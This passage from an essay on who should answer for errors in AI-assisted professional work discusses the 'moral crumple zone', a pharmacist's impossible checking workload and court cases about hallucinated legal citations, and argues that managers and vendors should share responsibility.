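If a professional cannot properly assess a system, requiring her to approve its output may protect her employer and the system's developer more than it protects patients or clients. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs the blame for a system she had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

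Suppose the pharmacist receives 60 recommendations an hour and a proper check takes 4 minutes. She can check at most 15 an hour, even if she does nothing else. If the hospital requires her to check all 60, she must either fall behind or approve at least 45 without a proper check. When one of those 45 harms a patient, her approval will be on record, and the hospital can point out that she broke its rule.

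This objection is weak in *Farris*, because the lawyer could have opened the sources himself. It is less clear in *Lacey*, where a lawyer at one firm used AI to produce an outline and sent it to lawyers at another, who used it in a brief. According to the order of the US District Court for the Central District of California (2025), apparently nobody at either firm checked the research. The order, quoted by EDRM, an organisation for specialists in electronic evidence, says that sending the material without disclosing its origin put the other lawyers "in harm's way". The lawyers who received the outline could still have looked up the citations, but they had less reason to suspect them than the lawyer who had used the AI.

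According to Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court*, the CPS told the court that the "operative cause was human error" in failing to verify the invented cases. The cases first appeared in one document, and a junior barrister then repeated them in another. To prevent this happening again, an organisation would also need to ask why they got through its working routine twice.

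Defenders of a duty to check can reply that an identifiable person has to be responsible. A patient cannot ask software to justify itself, and a court cannot suspend it from practice. If professionals could blame their tools, and developers could say they had warned users to check, a person harmed by the advice might find nobody who would remedy the harm. Personal responsibility also gives professionals a reason to check even when they are busy.

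This is a good argument for having an identifiable person, but that person need not be the last to approve the output. In *Ayinde*, the High Court also required people who run legal practices, such as managing partners, to take practical measures to ensure that their lawyers understand and meet their obligations when using AI. The court said it would ask in future cases whether they had done so.

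A hospital could divide responsibility in a similar way. The pharmacist would answer for the 15 recommendations she had time to check, and her manager for the decision to let the other 45 through. The vendor would answer for the accuracy it had claimed. The manager would then have a strong reason to find out how many of the 45 were wrong, and to hire another pharmacist if too many were.
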